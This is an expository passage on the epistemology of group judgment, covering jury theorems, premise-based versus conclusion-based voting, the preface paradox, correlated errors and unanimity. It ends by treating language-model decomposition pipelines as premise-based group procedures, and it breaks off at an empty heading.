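Yes-or-no votes don't show how confident the members are, so the same votes can support very different probabilities for the conclusion. Suppose the three conditions in the pay case are independent, and each employee is 90 per cent sure of each answer. If we average their probabilities, each condition comes out at 63 per cent, and the chance that all three hold is about 25 per cent. If we instead treat their opinions as independent pieces of evidence, starting from even odds, one vote against cancels one vote for. Each condition is then 90 per cent likely, and the chance that all three hold is about 73 per cent. If the employees are only 51 per cent sure of each answer, both methods put that chance at about 13 per cent.

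If the group asked its members for probabilities, it would also need to know something about the evidence behind them. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, object that most methods of pooling probabilities ignore this evidence. If B and C are confident in the guard because they both read the same test report, we should not count their opinions as independent. *Bayesian group belief* proposes that members report their probabilities from before they saw their evidence as well as their current ones, and argues that the group can then use all their information without anyone having to describe it. The earlier probability matters because a member who now reports 70 per cent has found evidence for the guard if they started at 50, but evidence against it if they started at 90.

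A group that states probabilities also needs a different measure of reliability, because a belief held at 70 per cent is not simply right or wrong. One possible measure is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80 per cent of the days for which she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Goldman objected that someone who is right 70 per cent of the time could become perfectly calibrated by giving every opinion a probability of 70 per cent. Dunn answers that we should also look at how the process would do in similar circumstances, where a merely lucky match between probabilities and outcomes would disappear.

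A group's belief can be justified even if the group does not use all the available information. Reliabilism requires only a process that is right often enough. The weather bureau's simple majority vote took no account of who the experts were, and it was still right 87.7 per cent of the time.

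## When reliable premises make a reliable conclusion

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem that helps explain why a simple majority like the weather bureau's can be right so often. Later writers used it to study how accurate a group's conclusion will be when the group votes only on the premises.

### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question that has a correct answer, such as whether the guard against electrocution would work. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is more than a half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards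 the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most of them are correct.

If *n* voters each have an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance *m* that a majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*)*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2. Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing them. With three voters the sum simplifies to *p*²(3 − 2*p*). If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75.3 per cent in a group of eleven, and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

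### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The theorem covers only one question at a time. In *Democracy and Argument*, the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz extend it to questions with two parts. In their example, a dean asks a department's members whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires being good enough at both teaching and research. The members can vote on each requirement separately (the premise-based procedure) or only on tenure (the conclusion-based procedure).

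The model keeps Condorcet's assumptions and adds others. The colleague has the same prior chance *q* of meeting each requirement, and meeting one doesn't change his chance of meeting the other. Each member judges each requirement correctly with probability *p*, whether or not the colleague meets it, and being right about teaching doesn't change a member's chance of being right about research.

Bovens and Rabinowicz first compare how often the two procedures reach the right answer *for the right reasons*, meaning with no mistakes along the way. Under the premise-based procedure, a majority must be right about teaching and a majority must be right about research, which has probability *m*². Under the conclusion-based procedure, a majority of members must each be right about both. Each member is right about both with probability *p*², so replacing *p* with *p*² in the majority formula gives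 the group's probability.

On this measure the premise-based procedure never does worse than the conclusion-based one. If most members are right about both requirements, most are right about teaching and most about research. The reverse does not hold, because the two majorities can consist of different people. For three members who are each right about each requirement 60 per cent of the time, the figures are 42.0 per cent for the premise-based procedure and 29.5 per cent for the conclusion-based one. For eleven such members, they are 56.8 and 16.6 per cent. The conclusion-based figure falls because each member is right about both requirements only 36 per cent of the time, so a majority who are right about both becomes less likely as the department grows.

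A group can also be right by mistake. If the colleague is a good researcher but a poor teacher, a department that believes the reverse will still correctly refuse tenure. When we count these successes too, the premise-based procedure is right with probability

*q*²*m*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)[1 − *m*(1 − *m*)] + (1 − *q*)²[1 − (1 − *m*)²].

The three terms cover the cases where a colleague meets both requirements, exactly one, and neither. In the middle case, the department reaches the wrong conclusion only if it is right about the requirement he meets and wrong about the one he fails. For the conclusion-based procedure, we first replace *m* with *p* in *m*² and in the two square brackets, which gives the probability that one member votes correctly in each case. We then apply the majority formula to each probability, weight the results, and add them up.

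These formulas give the following chances of a correct decision.

| Members | Reliability *p* | Prior chance *q* | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 55.1% | 50.0% |

The conclusion-based procedure does better in the first row, where the members are few and not very competent and the colleague probably does not deserve tenure. In each other row, changing just one of those conditions puts the premise-based procedure ahead. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006) that the premise-based procedure is still preferable for the most part.

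This pattern arises because the premise-based procedure approves tenure more often. If most members favour tenure, most must also think that the colleague meets each requirement, so the premise-based procedure grants tenure whenever the other procedure does, and sometimes when it doesn't. The case-by-case comparison in List's (2002) *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* implies that these extra approvals are all correct if the colleague meets both requirements, and all wrong if he doesn't. When few colleagues deserve tenure, most of the extra approvals are likely to be wrong. A larger or more competent department makes fewer of these mistakes, because its majorities seldom think that a colleague meets a requirement when he doesn't.

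If any one premise is enough for the conclusion, as with the legislators who had three possible reasons to protect a habitat, the premise-based procedure is instead the more cautious one, and the conclusion-based procedure does better when the conclusion is true.

### What an approval is worth

The conclusion-based procedure's lead in the first row of the table is less impressive than it looks. When *q* is a half, only a quarter of colleagues meet both requirements, so a dean who refused everybody without asking would be right 75 per cent of the time. That beats both procedures, although such a dean would never recognize a deserving colleague. List distinguishes positive from negative reliability, and the procedures differ on both. The premise-based procedure approves 42.0 per cent of deserving colleagues and turns down 80.7 per cent of undeserving ones, while the conclusion-based procedure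 approves 29.5 per cent and turns down 88.0 per cent.

Bovens and Rabinowicz observe that someone who thinks knowledge requires the right reasons will prefer the premise-based procedure, but that for a reliabilist the conclusion-based procedure may sometimes produce more knowledge. The claim about reliabilists follows only if we measure reliability by the share of all answers that are correct. Someone who has been told that the colleague deserves tenure wants to know how often the procedure is right when it gives that answer, and its accuracy when it denies tenure does not help much.

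On this measure, both procedures do poorly in the first row. Each premise starts at even odds, so a majority in its favour makes it 64.8 per cent likely to be true. The two premises are independent, so after both votes pass, the chance that both are true is 0.648², or 42 per cent. The group's conclusion is therefore probably false, even though every member is better than chance and the group reasons correctly from premises that are each probably true. An approval under the conclusion-based procedure is right only 45 per cent of the time.

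The 42 per cent is an average over close and unanimous votes. If the dean knows that both votes were two to one, each premise is only 60 per cent likely and the conclusion 36 per cent. If both were unanimous, each premise is 77 per cent likely and the conclusion about 60 per cent.

An approval under the premise-based procedure is more likely to be right than wrong only if the group has at least seven members of the same reliability. With 101 members, it is right about 96 per cent of the time. But small committees of moderately reliable people are common, and on these figures a committee of three that accepts two premises by majority is not thereby justified in believing what follows from them.

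### Large groups and specialists

The conclusion-based procedure can fail in large groups because a conclusion can be much harder to recognize than its premises. If members judge each of *k* premises correctly with probability *r*, independently, each will accept a true conclusion with probability *r*ᵏ. When this is less than a half, most members of a large group will miss the conclusion, and adding members makes the vote more likely to fail. List calculates that members therefore need a reliability above 0.71 on each premise when there are two premises, and above 0.79 when there are three. By the same formula, they need more than 0.93 when there are ten.

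In a large enough group, the premise-based procedure reliably reaches the right conclusion if members' reliability on each premise is above 0.5, because the jury theorem applies to each premise separately. List calls this an epistemic gain from disaggregation. His 2002 paper shows that if both premises are true and members' reliability is between 0.5 and 0.71, the two procedures almost certainly disagree in a large group. If either premise is false, they almost certainly agree. So when the procedures disagree in a large group of such members, the premise-based one is almost always right.

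When a group divides the premises among specialists, people may judge better because each concentrates on one question, but fewer of them vote on each premise. List calculates how much their reliability must rise to make up for having fewer votes. Suppose 50 people have a reliability of 0.6 on each of two premises. Two teams of 25 will outperform the whole group if specializing raises their reliability above 0.6393. The threshold is 0.6682 with three premises and 51 people, and 0.6915 with four premises and 52 people.

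These improvements are small because the random error in a vote shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters. The specialists' margin over one half must grow by a factor of roughly √*k* to make up for a panel 1/*k* the size. For two premises, a margin of 0.1 has to become about 0.14. More reliable specialists have to gain more because their margin is larger to begin with. If their reliability is 0.75, it must reach 0.8315 with two premises and 0.9098 with four.

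The same comparison applies to the pay case. If the three employees are each right 60 per cent of the time and all vote on the guard, the majority will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. The company would do better to ask a single engineer if that engineer is right more often than this, as most engineers surely would be. But a lone engineer has no colleagues to outvote a mistake, and when each premise depends on one person, the chance that at least one premise is wrong grows with the number of premises.

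### The preface paradox

Suppose ten judges each assess a different premise and are each right 95 per cent of the time. Each premise is initially as likely to be true as false, and the judges make their errors independently. If all ten accept their premises, the chance that the conclusion is true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With fourteen premises it falls to 49 per cent, so the conclusion is more likely to be false than true, even though each premise is 95 per cent likely to be true.

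The careful historian has the same problem, which philosophers call the *preface paradox* because authors often admit in a preface that some mistakes must remain, while standing by every sentence that follows. Two attractive ideas conflict here. The first is that a belief can be justified without being certain, if it is probable enough. The second, which underlies Goldman's rule for inferred beliefs, is that whatever follows from several justified beliefs is justified too. If justification requires a probability of at least 90 per cent, two independent premises that are each 95 per cent likely give a justified conclusion, since it is just over 90 per cent likely. Adding a third such premise lowers the conclusion's probability to 86 per cent, so it is no longer justified.

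One could defend the second idea by denying that justification depends on probability. The historian has a source for every statement and no evidence that any particular one is wrong, so on this view the historian does nothing wrong by believing them all. That may be a fair judgment of the historian's conduct, but a manager deciding whether to buy a safety device wants to know whether the company needs it. If the argument for buying it has fourteen premises and is more likely than not to contain a mistake, the care each specialist took is not a good reason to believe the conclusion. Groups whose conclusions other people will act on therefore have a further reason to give up Goldman's rule.

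A group with a premise-based procedure is in one respect worse off than the historian, who can believe every statement in the book and still decline to believe that the book has no mistakes. The group's rule turns its findings into a conclusion however many findings there are. The group could add an exception that leaves the conclusion open whenever the combined risk of error is too high. But it would then sometimes refuse to accept what follows from its own judgments, and List and Pettit's impossibility theorem requires a group to accept what follows.

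The alternative is to make the premises more secure. For a conclusion with ten independent premises to be 95 per cent likely, each premise must be about 99.5 per cent likely, which is hard for one judge to achieve. A panel can come closer. If three independent judges, each right 95 per cent of the time, vote on every premise, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. A conclusion with fourteen independent premises is then about 90 per cent likely, compared with 49 per cent for a single judge. A group therefore has more reason to assign several people to each premise when its argument is long.

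All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If ten premises are each 95 per cent likely, the conclusion could be as much as 95 per cent likely, if one underlying mistake would make them all false together, or as little as 50 per cent likely, if no two of them could be false at once. To work out how reliable the conclusion is, we therefore need to know how the judges' errors are related as well as how reliable the judges are.

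### Voters who share their evidence

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* also analyses how well groups perform epistemically. In *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012), the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani raises six objections to this analysis, but he suggests that the book's own tools could be redirected to address them.

The calculations above assume independence twice, which is an obvious weak point. They first assume that a voter who is right about one premise is no more likely to be right about another. List stresses that his results depend heavily on this. In the extreme case of dependence, each voter is right about both premises or wrong about both, and the two procedures always agree. Three voters of reliability 0.6 would then accept a true conclusion 64.8 per cent of the time instead of 42 per cent, and an approval would also be right 64.8 per cent of the time. This kind of dependence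 makes the assembled conclusion more trustworthy. It might arise if some cases are easy to judge in every respect and others are hard.

The model also assumes that voters are independent of one another, and the group is usually less reliable when they are not. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not make their votes independent, because common causes can still influence them. Jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake, as will experts who trained in the same methods or read the same test report.

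We can restore independence by describing the situation more fully. Once we take it as given that the witness is lying, one juror's mistake gives us no further evidence about whether the next juror is mistaken. But we can then no longer reasonably assume that jurors are right more than half the time, because jurors who hear a convincing liar are probably wrong. According to the Encyclopedia, Condorcet's two assumptions are in fundamental tension, because independence is plausible only if the description of the situation includes the common causes, and including them makes competence implausible.

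Suppose the evidence about a premise is sound 90 per cent of the time and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. Overall, each voter is right 66 per cent of the time, so Condorcet's theorem would imply that a very large group is almost never wrong. But such a group is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading, so its accuracy levels off at 90 per cent. If a long argument has ten premises, each with its own 10 per cent risk of misleading evidence, even an enormous group will get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

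Adding voters cannot raise that figure, because they would all see the same evidence. Testing the guard again by a different method would help more than having another hundred people read the report of the first test.

### Estimates of connected quantities

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the jury theorem from yes-or-no questions to estimates of quantities. They recommend taking the median, the middle estimate when all are listed in order. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to majority voting. When the statistician Francis Galton collected around 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair, the median was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

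When the quantities are connected, the median estimates can contradict one another. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the first multiplied by the second.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
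| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

The median estimates of output and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, whereas the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. If the panel instead derived GDP from the average estimates of output and employment, it would report 3,090 billion, a figure that no expert believes and that differs from the average GDP estimate of 3,016 billion. With quantities, two premises are enough for a group to reach a conclusion that no member accepts.

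Dietrich and List prove two theorems about the accuracy of a group that takes the median of its experts' judgments separately for each quantity. The first theorem assumes that the experts judge independently, are equally good, and are competent on every quantity. An expert is competent on a quantity if they are more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. As the group grows, its chance of getting each quantity exactly right increases and approaches certainty. The chance of an inconsistency approaches zero, because the true values are consistent with one another.

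The assumption that members are competent on *every* question is strong. It fails for the department whose members are right 60 per cent of the time about each requirement, because they recognize a deserving colleague only 36 per cent of the time. Such members become competent on the conclusion as well as the premises once their accuracy on each requirement reaches List's threshold of 0.71. Below that threshold, the first theorem applies to each premise but not to the conclusion.

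Dietrich and List regard the first theorem's assumptions as very unrealistic, largely because of common causes. Their second theorem therefore counts the common causes as part of the situation and requires only that experts *tend* to be competent. This means that an expert's chance of not guessing too high is above a half by any given amount at least as often as it is below a half by that amount, and likewise for not guessing too low. When this holds for a quantity, a larger group is still at least as accurate as a smaller one. But unless the experts are always competent, the group's accuracy does not approach certainty as the group grows. For example, the accuracy of the group with occasionally misleading evidence levels off at 90 per cent.

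To avoid inconsistency, the paper suggests taking medians only for the premises, such as output and employment, and calculating GDP from them. It claims that this method tracks the truth about the premises reasonably well if members tend to be competent on them. It does not prove a similar result for the calculated quantity, where the errors in the premises combine. If the panel's estimates of output and employment are both 10 per cent too high, its GDP figure will be 21 per cent too high. If one is 10 per cent too high and the other 10 per cent too low, the GDP figure will be only 1 per cent too low. An expert panel should therefore ask whether its errors in the premises are likely to be in the same direction.

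### Choosing which propositions to vote on

The air-pollution committee's verdict depended on which propositions it treated as premises. A group's verdict can also depend on how finely it divides a question. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe the structure of such a case, and we can apply it to their department. Suppose a colleague can meet the teaching requirement through good lecturing or good supervision, and the research requirement through publications or grants. One member credits him with good lecturing and publications, another with good supervision and grants, and the third with none of these. If the department votes on the four accomplishments, each fails two to one, and he is refused tenure. But he gets tenure if the department votes on the two requirements instead, because each passes two to one.

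Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure unstable for this reason and leave open how serious the problem is. It is certainly serious if someone who can predict the votes also chooses the questions. But the jury theorem suggests choosing the questions that members judge most reliably. Suppose members are right 60 per cent of the time about each accomplishment, and the colleague is neither a good lecturer nor a good supervisor. A member will be right about both only 36 per cent of the time, so in a large department most members will wrongly think he meets the teaching requirement. Separate votes on lecturing and supervision would very probably both correctly go against him. But if the members have watched the colleague teach for years and cannot easily say what he does well, they may judge his teaching more reliably as a whole, and should then vote on it as a whole.

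This test requires some idea of how reliable the members are on each question, which a group may not have. Dietrich and List add that it may be unclear which quantities in a complex system, such as the economy or the climate, are the basic ones. Their panel of experts could just as well treat GDP and output per worker as its premises. It would then divide the median estimate of GDP by that of output per worker and conclude that the country has 27.4 million workers instead of 26 million. If the experts have good employment records but only a rough idea of GDP, the lower figure is probably more accurate.

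## What the members' disbelief says about the conclusion

All three employees in the pay case think the sacrifice is a mistake. Whether their disbelief is a defeater for the group's conclusion depends on their reasons.

### Disbelief that repeats the votes

Employee A rejects the sacrifice because A thinks the guard would not work. The group already counted that opinion in the vote on the guard. If A has no other reason, treating A's rejection of the conclusion as further evidence counts the same opinion twice.

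In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, the economist Klaus Nehring (2005) makes this argument about three judges in a negligence case, whose votes on the three conditions for damages follow the same pattern as the employees' votes. Nehring assumes that evidence about one premise has no bearing on the others, so the judges' opinions on the premises contain everything they know about the verdict. Their unanimity against damages depends only on how the three rejections are distributed among them. If one judge had rejected all three premises and the others had accepted them all, the vote on each premise would have been the same, but two judges would have favoured damages. Nehring thinks this difference should not matter.

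### Three members and ninety-nine

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. Suppose each premise in the pay case starts at even odds, the premises are independent, and each employee has an independent 60 per cent chance of judging each premise correctly. A vote for a premise then multiplies the odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote against divides them by 1.5. After a two-to-one vote in favour, the odds on each premise are 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent. The chance that all three premises are true is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent.

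The votes raise the conclusion's probability above its initial 12.5 per cent, but the conclusion is still probably false. The employees are therefore right to disbelieve it, and they should still disbelieve it after seeing one another's votes.

This calculation does not use the fact that all three employees reject the conclusion. An outsider who learned only that fact should lower the conclusion's probability from 12.5 to about 9 per cent. If the outsider then learned how the employees voted on the premises, the probability should rise to 22 per cent, which is also what the votes alone would give.

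The result changes if a larger group divides in the same proportions, with a different third of the members rejecting each premise.

| Members | Vote on each premise | Probability of each premise | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 60% | 22% |
| 9 | 6 to 3 | 77% | 46% |
| 15 | 10 to 5 | 88% | 69% |
| 99 | 66 to 33 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The probability rises because it depends on the margin of votes, which is 33 in the largest group and only one in the smallest. All 99 members reject a conclusion that is almost certainly true. This was reasonable before the vote, because each member's own three judgments make the conclusion only 14 per cent likely. But they should all change their minds when they see the totals.

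If the three premises were true, each member would have a 21.6 per cent chance of accepting them all, so we would expect about 21 believers among the 99. The chance of finding none is about one in 29 billion. This gives us a strong reason to doubt the model, but it does not directly show that a premise is false. Once we know the totals, such a neat division of the rejections is equally improbable under the model whether the premises are true or false.

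Perhaps the group consists of three professions with 33 members each, and each profession teaches its members to distrust a different premise. If the members of each profession all repeat one shared judgment, the group has three independent judgments instead of 99, and the conclusion is only 22 per cent likely. The pattern is also far less surprising if only three judgments are independent than if all 99 are.

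Philosophers call information of this kind an *undercutting* defeater, because it weakens the grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, if someone infers from a wet pavement that it rained, learning that a street-cleaning lorry has just passed weakens their grounds, though it may still have rained. So in a large group, the fact that no member believes the conclusion can matter even if every member judges it only through its premises. Nehring allows for something similar in a footnote, saying that if members are not fully rational, the pattern of their judgments may reveal who is making mistakes.

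### The procedure's average and the votes in hand

On the same assumptions, the three employees' procedure is right about 82 per cent of the time but, as in the tenure case, most of its right answers are refusals. When it approves a sacrifice, it is right 27 per cent of the time, falling to 22 per cent when the vote on every premise is two to one. An average can also understate how reliable a particular approval is. A group of nine such people is right in only 39 per cent of its approvals, but if all nine accept every premise, the conclusion is 93 per cent likely to be true.

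The group knows how its members voted, so its justification should depend on how probable this conclusion is given those votes. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a blood test is right 95 per cent of the time should not trust the result if she also knows that a nurse contaminated the sample. A process reliabilist can agree by describing the process more narrowly, as accepting a conclusion in a group of three when each premise passes by one vote.

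On these figures the employees' group is not justified in believing that the sacrifice is right, but a group with more reliable members could be. When three equally reliable people accept three premises, each by two votes to one, the probability of the conclusion is the cube of their reliability. Each person must be right more than 79 per cent of the time for the conclusion to be more likely true than false, and about 97 per cent of the time for its probability to reach 90 per cent. A group that has no idea how reliable its members are cannot calculate this probability and has to rely on its track record.

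### Evidence about the conclusion as a whole

Members sometimes know something about the conclusion that their votes on the premises don't reveal. List describes a space agency board that must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. If a component is faulty, each expert may be more likely than not to notice that something is wrong, but unlikely to identify the right part. Suppose the experts all hear a strange vibration but blame different components. Each component then passes by a large majority, and the board concludes that the shuttle is safe. List shows that a large board of this kind would do better to vote directly on whether there is a risk.

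The employees might have similar evidence. Perhaps they know that most companies that bought such a guard regretted it, but not why. Nehring points out that someone with such evidence cannot treat the premises as independent. If these purchases usually fail, learning that the danger is serious and the guard effective should make an employee more inclined to think that the cost is too high. His argument for ignoring the members' disbelief therefore does not apply to these employees.

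Even modest evidence of this sort can make the conclusion more likely false than true. The fifteen-member group's conclusion is 69 per cent likely on the votes alone. Suppose the members also have a record of past purchases that is independent of their votes and three times as likely if the conclusion is false as if it is true. The record reduces the probability to 43 per cent. The group should count it only once, however many members have read it.

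A group can often find out what kind of disbelief it faces by asking its members for their reasons. "The guard won't work" adds nothing to a vote the group has already counted, but "these schemes never pay off" may be new evidence. It also helps to ask again after everyone has seen the votes. A member who still rejects a conclusion that the votes make very likely must either distrust their colleagues' judgment or know something the others don't, and the group should try to find out which.

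### Whether a group may override a unanimous judgment

Economists usually discuss this question in terms of the *Pareto principle*, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Nehring proves that a group that settles its premises one at a time often cannot guarantee that it will satisfy this principle. When a conclusion requires all of its premises, the group can satisfy the principle by requiring a large enough majority on each premise. But if a proposal passes when it meets at least two of four criteria, every rule that decides criterion by criterion will contradict a unanimous verdict for some combination of opinions, unless the rule makes one member a dictator.

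A group can avoid this by considering all the propositions together. Nehring discusses a rule that chooses the consistent set of judgments whose least popular judgment has the most support. The rule never overrides a unanimous judgment, because the opposite judgment has no support. But it can reverse the group's finding on one premise when members have changed their minds only about another. Suppose seven judges find by four to three that a defendant was negligent, and by four to three that he had no duty to take care, so he owes nothing. Two judges then decide that he did have a duty. Five of the seven still oppose damages, so under the rule the group drops the finding with the narrowest majority and declares that he was not negligent, although four judges still think he was. Nehring says the new finding looks like a rationalization of the verdict.

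Nehring thinks a group may override its members in some situations but not others. In his example, two partners consider an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent, and the other gives the reverse. Both conclude that the investment has a 9 per cent chance of success, just below the 10 per cent needed to break even. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent for both, which gives the investment a 25 per cent chance. Nehring argues that if the money is their own, they should follow their shared judgment and decline, partly because people have a right to make their own mistakes. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences don't matter in themselves, and the group may properly invest. He admits that this is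 somewhat paradoxical, because either trustee, acting alone, would rightly decline.

The distinction seems reasonable as an account of who should get their way, but ownership of the money does not affect how likely the investment is to succeed, which depends on the partners' evidence. If both began at even odds and have independent evidence, Bayes' rule supports the figure of 25 per cent. But then each partner should adopt that figure on hearing the other's estimates, and they would no longer agree to decline. Nehring assumes that they have already heard each other out and still disagree. Each must then think the other has misjudged something, and it is less clear that averaging their estimates produces a better one. He notes that another way of averaging, the geometric mean, would give each event 30 per cent and the investment 9 per cent.

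Before people share what they know, their unanimous disbelief in a claim can be excellent evidence that the claim is true. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. One ball in ten is white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is probably even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball will say no, because the other ball is probably black, and someone who drew a black ball will say yes for the same reason. If both say no, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The two people would reach the same conclusion if they heard each other's answers. Lackey's full-disclosure test is useful here because it is applied to the evidence people would have after talking.

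Mongin's main target is *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on what to do for conflicting reasons. In one example, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end the old way of life and would welcome that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge not to change it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organization no reason to build the bridge, though no reason against building it either.

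The employees' agreement is partly like this, because two of them reject each reason for opposing the sacrifice. But the reasons are compatible, and the sacrifice is a mistake if even one reason is correct. On the figures above, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one is. Finding that an agreement is spurious therefore removes one reason to defer to it, but the group still has to work out how likely the conclusion is.

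Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, extend the problem to people who withhold judgment. They examine the principle that if no member judges one option at least as good as another, the group should not do so either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo. In one possible future Ann gains 30 from the reform and Bob loses 70, and in the other Ann loses 70 and Bob gains 30. Both think the chance of the first future could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because each might benefit from the reform. Yet together they lose 40 in either future, so a group that weighs their interests equally should prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group following the principle must usually adopt one person's tastes, even when everyone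 considers the same range of probabilities.

They do endorse a weaker principle for options on which the members' tastes agree. Under this principle, Nehring's two trustees could not invest, since both want what is best for the child and neither thinks the investment is worthwhile. But Mongin's urn is a counterexample to the weaker principle too. If both people wanted to win a bet on whether the number of white balls was even, each would bet that it was odd, and they would be certain to lose. So a unanimous judgment need not bind a group whose members share the same aims but have not yet pooled their information.

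### Specialists who have no view

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2007) describes a committee in which half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half accepts the premise it knows about and rejects the other, so every member rejects the conclusion that there will be warming. Dietrich and List prove that, when the propositions are connected even in fairly weak ways, no rule can always let separate experts settle their own questions, respect every unanimous judgment, and remain consistent.

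The conflict disappears if at least one member defers to the other experts on their subjects. That member accepts all the experts' findings and so cannot consistently reject what follows from them. The conflict also disappears if one member has no opinions that could contradict the others' findings. The engineer who knows only that the guard works has no grounds for rejecting the sacrifice, so there is no unanimous judgment for the manager to override.

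Dietrich and List leave open whether following the experts or respecting unanimity is more likely to lead to the truth. A simple case suggests how much it matters whether members reject a premise or have no view on it. Suppose there are two independent premises, each as likely to be true as false, and two specialists who are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field. If each accepts the premise in their own field and has no view on the other, the conclusion is 81 per cent likely. If each also rejects the other's premise, and is right 60 per cent of the time outside their field, the probability falls to 73 per cent. The rejections lower the probability only a little because they come from people judging matters they know less about.

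Specialists who have never seen the whole argument may still react to its conclusion. If the manager shows the accountant the final recommendation and the accountant says it can't be right, the manager should ask why before buying the guard.

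## Answers that language models assemble from subanswers

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions. Developers can have an LLM answer a hard question in stages. An outer program splits the question into subquestions, sends each to a separate copy of the model, and combines the replies. Such a *decomposition pipeline* can produce an answer that none of its components would give. Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything, but we can study these cases by asking what a component would assert.

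In AI safety, the idea goes back to *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. A person who cannot answer a hard question alone splits it into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the replies. Developers then train the assistant to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved assistant. The method is meant to let people supervise AI on questions too hard for them to judge, as long as they can judge the parts. It works only if good grounds for trusting the parts are also good grounds for trusting the whole.

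### One question in three steps

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) uses the example "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" If every component answers correctly, the pipeline runs as follows.

| Component | Subquestion it receives | Subanswer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When did World War 2 end? | 2 September 1945 |
| 2 | Who was President on 2 September 1945? | Harry Truman |
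| 3 | Who was Harry Truman's wife? | Bess Truman |

The outer program inserts each subanswer into the next subquestion and reports the last one as the answer to the original question.

This is a distributed premise-based procedure, like the one with the inspector, the engineer and the accountant. The subanswers are the group's premises, and each component is a specialist assigned to one of them. Whoever writes the subquestions sets the agenda, and the outer program draws the conclusion, as the company's spreadsheet did. The third component outputs the name "Bess Truman", but only in reply to a question about Harry Truman's marriage. It receives no information about the war, so it is like the CERN technician or the separate programs in Nagel's Google example.

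These components work in sequence, unlike the company's specialists. The engineer tests the guard whatever the inspector finds, but an early mistake in the pipeline changes the later questions. Even a true subanswer can do this if it is too vague. If the first component outputs "1945", the second has to identify the President in 1945, but both Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman held the office that year. If it picks Roosevelt, the pipeline will answer "Eleanor Roosevelt". The conclusion is then false even though each component gave a true answer to its question. This cannot happen in the pay case, where the three conditions are fixed before anyone votes.

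Some pipelines end with a component that considers the conclusion, much like the official in Goldman's FBI example who pools the agents' reports. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes one for two-part questions, in which a final call to the model receives both subquestions and both subanswers and then answers the whole question.

### Asking each component the whole question

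We can test whether a component would assert the pipeline's answer by asking it the whole question in a fresh conversation. It might give the same answer, a different one, or "I don't know". If it answers "Eleanor Roosevelt", its answer implies that "Bess Truman" is wrong, since only one of them can have been First Lady when the war ended. If all the components are copies of one model, a single test covers them all, though it is sensible to repeat it because a model's replies can vary. If the pipeline uses several models, each needs its own test.

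The test shows how a component would answer a question it did not process while the pipeline ran. It is like asking the accountant, who has seen only the accounts, whether the company should buy the guard.

We could also show a component the assembled answer and ask if it is correct, but the reply may not be very informative. Bottman and colleagues asked language models whether proposed answers were correct, and found no significant correlation across models between confidence and accuracy on any of their four sets of questions.

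### When the direct and assembled answers differ

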